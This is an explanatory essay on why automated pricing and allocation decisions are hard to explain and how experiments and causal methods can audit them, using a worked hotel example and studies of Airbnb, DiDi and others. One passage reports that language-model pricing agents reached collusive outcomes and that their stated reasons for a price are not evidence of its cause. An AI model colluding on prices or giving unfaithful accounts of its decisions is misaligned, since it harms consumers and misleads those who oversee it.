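# Why automated pricing and allocation decisions are hard to explain, and how they can be audited

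## What does it mean to know why an algorithm set a price?

Algorithmic pricing means using computer programs to set prices automatically. Airlines have varied their fares with software for decades, and hotels, online retailers, ride-hailing firms and landlords have followed more recently. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that about a third of the sellers of Amazon's best-selling products were probably pricing this way. More than 60 companies offer such tools in Canada, according to *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a discussion paper from the country's Competition Bureau. Similar software allocates scarce resources, for example by assigning drivers to passengers, and changes a product's features, such as the videos a page offers a visitor. An automated decision system is software that does any of these things without a person approving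 each decision.

Suppose an 80-room hotel charges 100 on Monday evening for a room on a Saturday in June. By Tuesday morning its software has raised the price to 160, without anyone at the hotel changing anything. Someone who asks why may be asking about the system's workings, meaning what in the data and the program led to 160. They may be asking about the effect, meaning what a price of 160 did to bookings compared with some other price. Or, if every hotel in town now charges about 160, they may be asking about the market outcome, meaning how the hotels all arrived at similar prices.

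Each of these questions has an answer that starts with "because", so they are easy to confuse. Suppose the software's supplier shows that 160 followed from a jump in searches for that weekend. That answers the question about the software's workings but not the one about effect. A model can rely heavily on a quantity that has no influence on the outcome. Breakfast orders, for example, predict a full hotel very well, but ordering more breakfasts will not fill it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes the general point that a variable's relevance to a predictive model does not show whether it is a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, or neither. *FADO* (2026), a paper on causal explanation for tables of data, includes small artificial examples of mismatches between predictive importance and causal effect. In one, a consequence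 of the outcome predicts it strongly, although changing that consequence would not change the outcome. In another, a feature with little predictive importance would have a large effect if someone changed it. Tools that explain models are meant for examining the model, as *Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) argues, but researchers in many fields still use them to draw conclusions about the world.

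Conversely, the hotel's manager can know the effect of a price without knowing why the software chose it. Suppose she charges 160 on some nights and 130 on others, picked at random, and learns that 160 loses a few bookings but earns more overall. The software may still have chosen 160 for a bad reason, such as a broken data feed whose errors happened to improve the price.

Neither answer explains the price level across the town. Every hotel could truthfully report that it charges 160 because its rivals do, and all these reports together would not explain why the hotels charge 160 rather than 120. The cause could be a festival, higher costs, one supplier's software in every hotel, or tacit collusion, in which hotels keep prices high without an agreement because rivals punish price cuts.

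Different people need different answers. The manager needs to know the effect, because her profit depends on it, and enough about how the algorithm works to catch errors and explain prices to her guests. Jean-Manuel Izaret of the consultancy BCG told Spann and colleagues that sales staff must know why prices move because they have to explain them to customers. The researchers' survey of 83 pricing managers found that worries about "black box" software and losing control were among the reasons for not adopting it.

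The guest needs to know only which changes, if any, to her details or timing would have made the room cheaper. Respondents to a Canadian consultation said that consumers struggle to understand and challenge how firms set prices, according to Lexpert's *Algorithmic pricing could spur anticompetitive behaviour*. The consultation drew more than 100 submissions (Competition Bureau, 2026). The authority is mostly concerned with the market outcome, and to explain it may need to examine several firms' systems at once.

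### The causal vocabulary

An intervention is a change made to one factor from outside to see its effect. If the manager overrides the software and charges 130 on Saturdays picked by coin toss, she has intervened on the price.

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one factor been different, such as the bookings this same Saturday would have brought at a price of 130. Nobody can observe it, because the Saturday happens only once. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) distinguishes two easily confused questions: what would happen if the hotel used a different pricing rule, and what a different price would have changed on this particular night, given everything that actually occurred. The second question is much harder to answer because it requires a full model of how bookings come about, as well as data on what happened under the old rule.

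Confounding is a link between two quantities that arises because a third affects both. For example, a festival fills the town and also leads a hotel's pricing software to raise room prices, so in the hotel's records, prices are high on nights when the hotel is full.

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what a system does based on what it observes. A pricing policy might include "charge 160 when searches double", for example. Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best in order to learn their effects. Firms limit exploration because it costs money. Rawat describes how Meta, to collect data, added random noise to its automated advertising bids on a fraction of traffic for two weeks and lost about half a percent of performance.

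### Four ways to arrive at 160

The oldest design combines a demand forecast with an optimiser. The software first assumes how demand depends on price, for example that a − b × p rooms are sold at price p, and estimates a and b from past data. It then computes the price with the highest profit. If each room costs c, profit is (p − c) × (a − b × p), and the best price is a/(2b) + c/2. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) gives this formula.

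Using invented numbers, suppose c is 20 and b is 0.5. On an ordinary Saturday a is 90, so the formula gives a price of 90 + 10 = 100, and the hotel expects to sell 40 rooms. Overnight the festival dates come out, searches jump, and the estimate of a rises to 150. The formula now gives 150 + 10 = 160, and the hotel expects to sell 70 rooms. This is a complete account of the workings, and a manager could check it by hand.

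The software can still be wrong about how price affects demand. Suppose festival visitors are more sensitive to price than it assumes, and b is really 0.75. At 160 the hotel sells 30 rooms and makes a profit of 4,200. The best price would have been 110, for a profit of about 6,075. The program hid nothing and ran correctly, but its demand model was mistaken, and reading the formula would not reveal that.

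Explaining the forecast is also different from explaining the price. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes a model's predictions from the decisions made with them. Retail managers in a case study by Spann and colleagues set maximum prices and limited overnight price changes, among other constraints. If the hotel had capped its price at 150, the same forecast would have led to a price of 150, and the cap would be the reason for that price.

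A bandit algorithm can set prices without a demand curve. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, describe how the software picks a price from a set, observes the profit, updates its strategy and picks again. It learns nothing directly about the prices it did not charge. In one standard version, each price has a weight based on the rewards it has earned so far, and the software draws a price at random in proportion to the weights. If the weights for a room are 5 for a price of 100, 3 for 130 and 2 for 160, the software has a 20% chance of charging 160. An engineer asked why the room costs 160 tonight could explain why that price had a 20% chance, but beyond that could say only that the random draw selected it.

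The same loop can test three versions of a booking page. YouTube's recommender, which selects the videos a viewer sees, is a large-scale example of feature adjustment. Its learning method is more elaborate than a bandit, but it explores for the same purpose. Rawat reports a live test in which the company trained the system partly on data from 5 percent of traffic, where recommendations had a random element, and viewing time rose by 0.07 percent.

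Reinforcement learning also takes account of the state of the system, such as the day of the week or the stock left, and aims to maximise the total reward over a sequence of decisions. Rawat describes how China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, used it to set discounts. The software divided the 90 days before each night's stay into ten periods. In each period it chose an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 percent, based on the average room rate achieved so far. After each night, it updated a running average of the revenue that had followed each discount in each situation. About nine times in ten it then used the discount with the highest average, and otherwise it explored discounts no more than one step away from the best. A conventional optimiser converted the discount into numbers of rooms for direct bookers, members and travel agencies. In a 2015 pilot in five Shanghai hotels, revenue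 per available room rose by an estimated 11.8 percent. The chain chose this design partly because hotel managers will not act on an allocation they cannot explain, and they can read the learned policy in a table.

Resource allocation at the ride-hailing company DiDi, also in Rawat's survey, is harder to follow. Every two seconds the software matches waiting passengers with free drivers. It scores each possible pair by the fare, the pickup distance, the chance that the trip goes ahead, and the difference between what the driver can expect to earn later at the destination and at the present location. The system keeps those expected earnings in a table, which it updates every ten seconds using data from new trips. A driver may therefore miss a nearby passenger because of a value calculated less than a minute earlier. In a test across five cities the system raised driver income by 1.342 percent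 on average, but a driver cannot learn from that average why he or she missed a particular passenger.

A language-model agent is the newest kind of pricing algorithm. The seller writes a goal in ordinary words, such as earning as much as possible from the rooms this season, and adds recent prices and bookings. The model generates text that contains a price, other software posts the price, and the results go into the next request. There is no written demand curve or table of averages to inspect, because the policy is the model and the instruction together. Spann and colleagues cite work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language models that set prices directly reached collusive outcomes. The model will also generate reasons for its price of 160 on request, but by themselves they are not evidence of what produced the price.

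In many real hotels, a manager decides whether to use the price the software recommends. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that this arrangement and full delegation are both common. The manager's involvement can make a price harder to explain. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) uses detailed room-price data and finds that managers face real costs in changing prices. These costs come partly from the volume of recommendations, according to a University of Salzburg summary, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*. In the paper's model, the recommendations are strategically biased as a result. The 160 on the manager's screen would then not be the software's estimate of the best price, and an explanation of it would have to include her own slowness to act.

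### Complexity and secrecy

A decision is opaque when someone responsible for it or affected by it cannot find out why it was made. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a paper for the Montreal research centre CIRANO, Marty and Warin (2025) distinguish two forms of opacity. Natural opacity comes from the complexity of the pricing mechanism, including its trade-off between exploring and using the information it already has. Firms create constructed opacity deliberately, possibly to hinder regulators but mainly, in Marty and Warin's view, to make offers harder for consumers to compare.

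Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Publishing everything about a hotel's pricing system would end the secrecy, but the system might remain just as hard to understand. A better explanation tool doesn't help a guest if the hotel denies them access to the system. Even a very simple rule, such as "add 20 percent for anyone who books by phone", is opaque to callers if the hotel keeps it secret.

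A pricing system can be complex without being opaque. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), the philosopher Bram Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. He understands causal explanation in terms of interventions, so a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, with the other causes left alone, goes along with a change in the outcome or in its probability. A guest who knows that booking three weeks earlier would have brought the price down to 110 therefore has part of the explanation, even if she has never heard of a demand curve. Vaassen compares this to a volume control, since people understand what turning it does without knowing the electronics.

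It follows that the same system can be opaque to the guest and transparent to the engineer, and that opacity comes in degrees. It also follows that a true and detailed disclosure can fail to help the person who receives it. Vaassen imagines a rejected job applicant who is correctly told that one numbered node in a network activated a second and inhibited a third, but who can do nothing with that information.

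One objection is that this holds software to a standard nobody applies to people, since hiring committees don't have to explain their decisions at the level of neurons. Vaassen replies that he asks committees and machines only for the factors that reliably make a difference, which seems a good answer. His definition carries over to hotel pricing better than his moral argument does. He wants transparency because people need to know how to influence decisions that shape their lives, such as those about jobs, college places or very large insurance premiums, and a hotel room rate is not one of them. The definition also covers only how the system produces its output, not how that output then affects bookings.

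### Is any of this new?

Steve Tadelis, a Berkeley economist who studies online markets, says that pricing software may be a new tool, "but the behavior isn't" new. In *Can Computers Engage in Anticompetitive Behavior?*, an interview published by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, he points out that firms have long followed predetermined pricing rules. The owner of a petrol station, for example, checks the price across the street and matches it or undercuts it by a fixed amount. Software now does this checking.

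He is largely right about the effect and the market outcome. The station owner did not know how an extra cent affected her sales, and a street full of owners matching one another's prices could settle at a high price without computers. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the point. Participants built pricing rules on a dashboard, and the rules then competed over many periods. The researchers varied features that are common in commercial repricing tools: warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies, and advice from a language model. Although people built the rules themselves, most of these changes to the dashboard raised market prices, because participants started with higher prices and designed more cooperative rules.

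The comparison with the petrol station does not extend to how the software works. The owner can state her rule, and it stays the same until she changes it. The Competition Bureau distinguishes rules-based systems, whose rules only people change, from learning systems, which revise their own behaviour as the market reacts. An investigator who reads the code of a learning system finds the procedure for learning. At China Lodging, that would be an instruction to average past revenue and favour the best discount, and whether the software discounts heavily on a quiet Tuesday would depend on the averages. Marty and Warin similarly warn that, in competition cases, a review of the code alone may miss a collusive strategy that the software learned and nobody programmed.

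These decisions are also hard to explain because the policies behind them keep changing. By the time a DiDi driver complains about a lost trip, the table behind the decision has been updated, and the policy that made it no longer exists unless the company stored a copy. An investigator can freeze a policy by switching off learning and exploration, so that it gives the same output each time it meets the same situation. But a policy frozen in October is not the one that priced the room in June. If the rival hotels also use learning software, what each system has learned depends on what the others were doing while it learned, so one hotel's system cannot be fully explained by examining that system alone.

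Tadelis concedes some of this. Learning the number of cents would have been enough for the petrol station, but he told Analysis Group that finding out whether a given pricing algorithm can collude tacitly may require understanding its code or testing it in a simulated environment.

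## Why do a firm's own records not show what its automated decisions did?

The hotel's records contain every price it has charged and every room it has sold. Even if every entry is correct, they can badly mislead the manager when she uses them to find out what charging 160 did to bookings.

Suppose the hotel has quiet nights and busy nights, and that rooms cost nothing to provide. On quiet nights it can sell 100 − 0.5p rooms at price p, so the best price is 100, at which it sells 50 rooms. On busy nights it can sell 160 − 0.5p rooms, so the best price is 160, at which it sells all 80 of its rooms. The software always charges the best price. After a year, the records contain many nights with 50 rooms sold at 100 and many with 80 rooms sold at 160. Sales rise by 30 rooms when the price rises by 60, so each extra unit of price seems to add half a room in sales, although raising the price by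 one unit on any given night actually reduces sales by half a room.

High demand raises both a hotel's price and its number of guests, so in its records higher prices seem to bring more guests. This is confounding. A manager who believed the records would charge 120 on a quiet night, expecting to sell 60 rooms for 7,200, but she would sell only 40 for 4,800, less than the 5,000 she made before. Software that refitted its demand curve to these records would raise prices to the hotel's cap, because revenue would seem to keep rising with price.

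Adding nights with other levels of demand doesn't help. If the hotel sells a − b × p rooms at price p, and rooms cost nothing to provide, the best price is a/(2b). At that price it sells a/2 rooms, which is b times the price. Demand changes a but not b, so every correctly priced night lies on the same rising line, whose slope is the true effect of price on rooms sold with its sign reversed.

Comparing quiet nights only with other quiet nights does not solve the problem, because the price on quiet nights is always 100. The records show how many rooms sell at 100, but not how many would sell at any other price. Demand might be 100 − 0.5p or 150 − p, since both give 50 rooms at 100, but in the second case the hotel should be charging 75. The more closely the software follows its rule, the less its records show about other prices, so a system that sometimes charged 110 by mistake would leave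 better evidence.

Real hotels have this problem too. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, studied about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over 14 months. They first estimated how price affected bookings, controlling for many seasonal factors but not using the software's price recommendations. In these estimates, higher prices often appeared to increase bookings or barely change them. Even when higher prices appeared to reduce bookings, the estimated drop was so small that it implied the hotels should have been charging far more.

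Collecting more data does not solve the problem of estimating how prices affect demand. *From Confounding to Learning* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2025) analyses platforms that add a service fee to sellers' prices, as food-delivery companies do. It shows that the error in a simple regression does not shrink as the records grow, and that the estimated demand curve can even slope upwards when supply is stable. According to *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026), rivals' prices also distort the estimate if the seller doesn't observe them.

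### Sold-out nights

Booking records count the rooms people bought, which can be fewer than the rooms they wanted. Suppose the manager forgets to approve the price increase before a busy night, and the price stays at 100. At that price 110 people want a room, but the hotel has only 80. The records show 80 rooms sold at 100 and 80 sold at 160 on the same kind of night, as if price made no difference. Her mistake could have shown how price affects bookings, because for once the price varied while underlying demand stayed the same, but the records leave out the 30 people who wanted a room at 100 and couldn't get one.

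Statisticians call such data censored. Leaving out sold-out nights doesn't solve the problem, because those are the nights with the highest demand. To estimate the 30 missing guests, an analyst has to either make assumptions about how demand varies or count the people who searched and left, some of whom were only looking. A guest who finds Friday full may also try for Saturday, so one night's demand depends on another's. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) addresses both problems together, for sellers who must choose prices and stock from past records.

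### Retraining on the system's own decisions

Most pricing systems re-estimate demand as new sales come in, and those sales depend on what the system did before. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) shows how this can go wrong for an airline that sells cheap and full-fare tickets for the same flight. The airline reserves some seats for full-fare customers and uses past full-fare sales to decide how many. But some customers who would pay the full fare buy a cheap ticket if one is available. If the airline releases more cheap seats, full-fare sales fall, its estimate of full-fare demand falls with them, and it releases still more cheap seats for the next flight.

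Kleywegt and colleagues give the example of a plane with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The airline believes that an average of 75 customers want cheap tickets and that 75 others will then come and pay the full fare. In fact, about 50 will buy only cheap tickets, 50 will buy only full-fare tickets, and 50 will take either but prefer the cheap ones. The best policy is to protect 95 seats for full-fare customers. The airline's standard rule is to protect the number of seats that full-fare demand has a 30 percent chance of not exceeding (1 − 0.7/1 = 0.3). Under its mistaken beliefs, that number is 70, which is a moderate error. But when Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that kept updating from its own full-fare sales, the number of protected seats fell over many flights to the worst possible value, so updating the wrong model did more harm than leaving it unchanged.

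The spiral can occur even without censoring. Kleywegt and colleagues also consider an airline that can observe customers after the plane is full. Its count of full-fare demand still depends on how many cheap seats it released.

Feedback can also push estimates up. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a delivery platform that sets riders' bonuses using performance scores. Larger bonuses give riders a reason to press customers for good ratings, so the scores make bonuses look more effective than they are. Let θ be the true effectiveness of bonuses, and suppose the platform sets their strength equal to its latest estimate of θ. In a simple version of the model, the next estimate is θ + β × (current strength), where β measures how much bonuses inflate the ratings. If β is 0.5 and the platform starts at the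 correct strength, its first estimate is 1.5θ. It raises the bonuses to match, and its next estimate is 1.75θ. Over many rounds, the estimate approaches θ/(1 − β), which is twice the true value.

At that point the new data are consistent with the policy and the estimates stop changing, so a manager could easily assume the estimates are right. Li and colleagues call the extra error reinforcement bias. In their numerical example, where the true value is 0.25 and β is 0.5, the error is 0.25 if bonuses have no effect on the number of future users and 0.36 under the strongest effect they tabulate.

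### Trials that end early

Firms often test several versions of a page or a price and drop the ones that start badly. Suppose the hotel tests new booking pages, each with a one-in-two chance of success in any trial. It drops a page if the first trial fails and otherwise tries it once more. Of 100 such pages, 50 fail the first trial and have a recorded success rate of 0. Another 25 succeed twice, for a rate of 1, and the last 25 succeed and then fail, for a rate of 0.5. The average recorded rate is 0.375, although every page's true rate is 0.5.

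The trials were sound, and the totals of 75 successes in 150 trials are correct. The bias appears when a firm calculates a rate for each page, which it has to do to compare pages. Anyone who looks only at the 50 pages that got a second trial makes the opposite error, because the average rate for those pages is 0.75.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general version of this result under two conditions. First, other things being equal, a better average so far never makes the system less likely to choose an option. Second, when the system passes over an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it chooses. Under these conditions, the expected recorded average of every option is at or below its true mean, and the two are equal only if the number of trials does not depend on the option's results. This happens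 because an option with a lucky start gets more trials, which pull its average back towards its true mean, while one with an unlucky start gets fewer trials to correct its low average.

Their smallest example has two options with true success rates m₁ and m₂. Each gets one trial, and a third trial goes to whichever did better, or to the first option if they tie. The bias of the first option is −½ × m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂. If m₁ is 0.5 and m₂ is 1, as in the hotel's case, the bias is −0.125.

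Several common bandit algorithms meet both conditions. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, an algorithm that gives extra chances to little-tried options soon estimated the best option accurately, because it chose that option often, but continued to underestimate the others. Such a system may serve its owner well and still leave poor evidence about the prices it stopped using. China Lodging's software followed a similar rule, usually choosing the discount with the best average, so its averages for rarely used discounts were probably too low. The theorem also assumes that each option's true mean stays fixed. In a hotel where demand changes with the season, the averages are also confounded.

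One remedy is to estimate success only from trials that played no part in the choice. For the booking pages, using only the first trial of each gives the correct average of 0.5 but discards a third of the data. Nie and colleagues also propose a statistical correction that adjusts for how the algorithm selected its data, which a firm can use only if it recorded the selection rule.

### Changes that happen together or go unrecorded

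Suppose that on quiet nights the software starts charging 90 instead of 100, and on the same day a booking site moves the hotel up its rankings. Sales rise from 50 rooms to 65. We know from the demand curve that the price cut accounts for 5 of the extra 15 rooms, but the manager doesn't have the demand curve. If the two changes always occur together, her records are consistent with any split of the 15 rooms between them. Releasing more rooms to travel agents or redesigning the booking page at the same time would add more unknowns. Firms sometimes combine changes deliberately. Spann and colleagues mention joint targeting of advertising and prices as one way to coordinate algorithmic pricing with promotion.

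Incomplete logs make it harder to tell what the software did. If the supplier installs a new forecasting model on 1 June and prices rise that week, an analyst without a record of the model version may attribute the whole rise to summer demand. If the records contain only a final price of 160, the analyst cannot tell whether the software recommended it this morning or last week, or whether the manager overrode the recommendation.

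### What the corrections assume

The standard way to estimate how price affects sales from confounded records is to find an instrumental variable, something that changes the price but is otherwise unrelated to demand. Costs are the classic example. If cleaning a room starts to cost 20, the best price on a quiet night rises from 100 to 110 and sales fall from 50 to 45. Guests don't care what cleaning costs, so the whole drop comes from the price. Sales fell by 5 when the price rose by 10, which gives the correct effect of −0.5. But Garcia and colleagues point out that cost changes in service industries are rare and often hard to identify.

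Garcia and colleagues use the managers' delays instead. The managers in their data followed the software's recommendations closely, but often late. One hotel's manager seldom changed prices on Thursdays and Sundays, although new recommendations arrived fairly evenly through the week. Suppose a concert is cancelled and the recommended price for that night falls from 160 to 100, but the manager is busy and leaves it at 160. The hotel sells 20 rooms. On similar nights when she acts in time, it sells 50 at 100. The hotel sells 30 fewer rooms when the price is 60 higher, which is again an effect of −0.5 rooms per unit of price. By including the recommendations in their analysis, Garcia and colleagues obtained plausible negative effects of price on sales.

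This works only if the recommendation reflects everything the manager knows about demand, and if the remaining differences between recommended and actual prices have nothing to do with demand. Suppose the software recommends 100, but the manager has heard about a large wedding and charges 160. The hotel sells 80 rooms. The log shows the same two prices as it did after the cancelled concert, but this time the comparison gives +0.5. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when people depart from recommendations because of private information, and give the example of a loan officer who knows a client personally. They argue that inattention was the main reason the hotels' actual prices differed from the recommended ones. Just over half of all price updates came from managers accepting a whole week's recommendations for a room type at once, which looks more like saving effort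 than acting on private knowledge. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out that managers sometimes set prices using private knowledge of demand.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, a later paper by the same economists, finds that the software's recommendations are strategically biased. The method can still work, because the analyst only needs to be able to infer the demand information behind a recommendation, and in simulations with biased recommendations the estimates remained valid. The method would be unreliable if the software gave the same recommendation for nights with different demand.

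Li and colleagues build instruments into reinforcement learning, so that the system corrects its estimates as it learns. Their method also assumes that the instrument affects the system's next state only through the decision. A manager's absence would violate this assumption if it left complaints unanswered, because bad reviews would reduce next month's demand. The instrument must also affect the decision strongly enough, since weak instruments can bias the estimates.

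Their method is hard to apply to their own bonus example. Large bonuses inflate the ratings, so anything that made the bonuses larger would normally inflate the ratings too and would therefore not be a valid instrument. The method seems better suited to their other application, share buybacks, where short-term movements in a company's valuation can influence both the decision to buy and the measured return.

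Ai and colleagues use the platform's fee as the instrument. The platform sets the fee before the unpredictable part of demand occurs, so the fee is unrelated to that part, even if it depends on past sales. This holds only if the logged data include everything predictable about demand that influenced the fee. If a manager raised fees because of an unrecorded rumour, the correction would fail. The model also assumes that the relation between price and quantity is roughly linear and that buyers care less about the future than the platform does. Very patient buyers could hold back purchases to bring fees down.

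The fee must also vary for some reason other than the recorded features of demand. On a delivery platform, changes in what restaurants offer can make it vary. If supply never changes, the features completely determine the fee, and the calculation divides by zero. The hotel has a similar problem because its quiet nights all have the same price. Ai and colleagues solve this by having the platform add small random changes to its fee, which shrink to a tenth of their original size after 10,000 rounds. Even with the best possible algorithm, the total revenue lost while learning then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a platform that runs a hundred times as many rounds loses about ten times as much.

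## Which experiments can show what an automated decision did?

The hotel's manager can learn how price affects bookings by setting some prices at random. Suppose that on each quiet night she tosses a coin and charges 90 for heads and 110 for tails, instead of the 100 her software recommends. Demand on quiet nights is 100 − 0.5p, so she sells 55 rooms on average at 90 and 45 at 110. Sales fall by 10 when the price rises by 20, which gives the true slope of −0.5. If demand were instead 150 − p, which her records also could not rule out, she would sell 60 rooms on average at 90 and 40 at 110, and she would learn that she should charge 75.

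The coin works because nothing about the night affects how it lands, whereas in her old records high demand raised the price. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) argue in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that randomisation is the only correct answer to confounding, because it also removes the influence of factors nobody has thought of.

The experiment costs the hotel money, because at either price it earns 4,950 a night, 50 less than at 100. That is only 1 percent, but bookings vary by chance, so she needs many nights. If their standard deviation is 10 rooms, she needs about 100 nights to estimate the slope with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.1. The total cost is then 5,000, or one quiet night's revenue. Prices of 80 and 120 would lose 200 a night but give the same precision in 25 nights, so they would also cost 5,000 in total.

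She also has to charge the price set by the coin toss, because overriding it when she hears about a wedding would bring back the confounding. Guests on one night must also not react to the price of another. Suppose that on each expensive night five guests notice that a nearby night costs 90 and book that instead. She then sells 60 rooms at 90 and 40 at 110, concludes that demand is 150 − p, and cuts her price to 75. Her actual revenue falls from 5,000 to about 4,690, although she ran the experiment as planned.

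### When one seller's price changes another's sales

The guests who switched nights are an example of interference, which happens when treating one unit in an experiment changes the outcomes of other units. Interference is a bigger problem on platforms, where buyers compare many sellers on one screen.

Suppose every seller on a platform sells 100 units. If all of them cut their prices, each sells 110, because the lower prices attract some new buyers. If a random half cut their prices, those sellers sell 120 each and the rest sell 90. The difference between the two groups is 30 units per seller, but a cut by all sellers would raise sales by only 10 each. Of the 20 units of error, 10 are sales that each of the other sellers lost to the price-cutters. The other 10 are sales that each price-cutter would lose if everyone else cut prices too.

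This mistake can lead a platform to make the wrong decision. Suppose the cut lowers the price from 10 to 9, and the goods cost nothing to supply. In the experiment, sellers who cut their price earn 1,080 each and the others earn 900, so the cut looks profitable. When the platform extends it to everyone, each seller earns 990, less than the 1,000 they earned before the cut.

Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, show that such reversals always favour lower prices. An experiment can make a profitable price rise look harmful or a harmful cut look profitable, but it always gets the direction right when lower prices really are better. A firm that trusts these tests will therefore tend to set its prices too low. Johari and colleagues put published estimates for Airbnb, the accommodation platform, into their model and found that a test that randomised prices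 by listing could have got the direction wrong in every American city market they examined. This is a calculation from a model rather than a record of mistakes Airbnb made, but randomising by listing is the usual way to test price changes.

They also propose a correction that requires the firm to split its units equally between the old and new price. In the example, average sales rise from 100 to 105 when half the sellers have the lower price. If sellers are alike and the price change is small, lowering the price for the other half should add about another 5, giving the correct total increase of 10. This calculation requires an accurate figure for what sales would have been without the test, and it is less reliable when sellers differ or the price change is large.

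### Randomising groups of sellers

Another remedy is to give the same price change to all sellers that compete with one another. If every seller in one town cuts prices and no seller in another does, sales are 110 in the first and 100 in the second, and the comparison gives the true gain of 10. This works as long as buyers don't shop in both towns.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb ran two kinds of fee experiment at once to measure how much interference between listings affects the results. The company grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random 25 percent of clusters, it assigned the higher or lower fee separately to each listing. In the other 75 percent, every listing in a cluster got the same assignment. In the listing-by-listing test, the estimated loss from the higher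 fee was 0.345 bookings per listing. Comparing this with the clustered test, Holtz and colleagues attribute 19.76 percent of that loss to interference.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version, describes the test, which ran for six days in March 2019 on about 4.6 million listings. The company formed the clusters from records of which listings people viewed in the same search session, since those listings compete. Guests still compare listings in different clusters, so some interference remains and the estimate is a minimum. The estimate is also not very stable, because the 2020 version put the share at 32.60 percent, plus or minus about 13 points. Both versions support the claim that interference was substantial, but I would not use either number as a general correction factor.

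The second experiment in the 2020 version is more relevant to automated pricing, but its result is less clear. Airbnb suggests prices to its hosts, and it tested a new version of the algorithm that generally suggested higher ones. The listing-by-listing test showed a loss of 0.106 bookings per listing and the clustered test a loss of 0.051, which would mean that interference accounted for more than half of the apparent effect. But the margin of error was larger than the estimate. Many hosts ignore or limit the suggestions, so changing the algorithm alters only some prices, which makes any effect harder to detect. Holtz and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 3.45 times as many listings as the more than 4.5 million they had, and few firms could run a test that large.

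Cluster size is a compromise. Guests' searches often cross the boundaries of small clusters, so some interference remains. Large clusters contain more of the competition, but there are fewer of them to compare, so chance differences between them affect the results more.

Some platforms can randomise buyers and sellers at the same time and apply the change only when both the buyer and the seller are in the treatment group. Holtz and colleagues note that this reduces the bias without much loss of precision, but that it doesn't suit every change. A new tool for setting prices, for example, can only go to sellers.

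### Switching a whole market back and forth

If a ride-hailing company gives a new fare algorithm to half the drivers in a city, it will also affect the other half, because they all compete for the same passengers. In a switchback experiment, the company applies one algorithm to the whole city for an hour or two, then randomly chooses which to use next, and repeats this for a few weeks. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, explain that this treats the city as a single unit, so drivers using different algorithms never compete at the same moment.

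Switching rules by the hour can mislead because one hour affects the next. Suppose a new dispatch rule leaves drivers in better places. It adds no rides in its own hour but produces 10 extra in the following hour, whichever rule is then in use. If the city normally has 100 rides an hour, using the new rule permanently would raise that to 110. But if the company alternates the rules every hour, the new rule's hours have 100 rides and the old rule's hours have 110, so the better rule appears to lose 10 rides an hour. Choosing the rule by coin toss each hour would wrongly make the two look equal.

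The company can solve this by counting only hours that follow an hour under the same rule. In those hours, there are 110 rides under the new rule and 100 under the old one. With a fresh coin toss every hour, this discards half the data. If the effects last two hours, it discards three quarters, leaving only about 84 of the 336 hours in a two-week test. Tossing the coin less often keeps more hours, but a storm or a football match can then fall entirely under one rule. Bojinov and colleagues work out when to toss the coin, and with what odds, so that the estimate varies as little as possible in the worst case. Their method requires knowing how long the effects of a decision last, but not a model of how passengers and drivers behave. For surge pricing they cite one to two hours, depending on the size of the city. Where the duration is unknown, they suggest running several switchbacks to find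 it.

Effects may also fade gradually instead of stopping. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that the error of a standard switchback then shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of its length, so a test eight times as long can at best halve the error. If the company discards the data from a fixed period after every switch, the error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the length. Overlapping tests can also distort the comparison, for example when a bonus for drivers starts halfway through a fare experiment. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) treats such overlap as a separate source of bias and proposes using the results of past experiments to simulate several designs and choose between them.

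Switchback experiments suit ride-hailing better than room rentals. Airbnb guests often visit the site several times over days or weeks before they book, as Holtz and colleagues point out. A guest who sees a price of 90 in the morning and 110 in the evening has experienced both, so an analyst can't attribute his decision to either price alone.

### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

All these experiments compare policies that the firm has used. Bottou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, wanted to evaluate changes to the advertising system of its search engine, Bing, before building them. A normal test required a complete version of the new system and usually took a couple of months.

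If a system makes some of its choices at random and records the probability of each choice, an analyst can reuse those records to evaluate a different policy. The method gives more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often, and less to those it would make less often:

estimated result = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × P*(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P(aᵢ | xᵢ)

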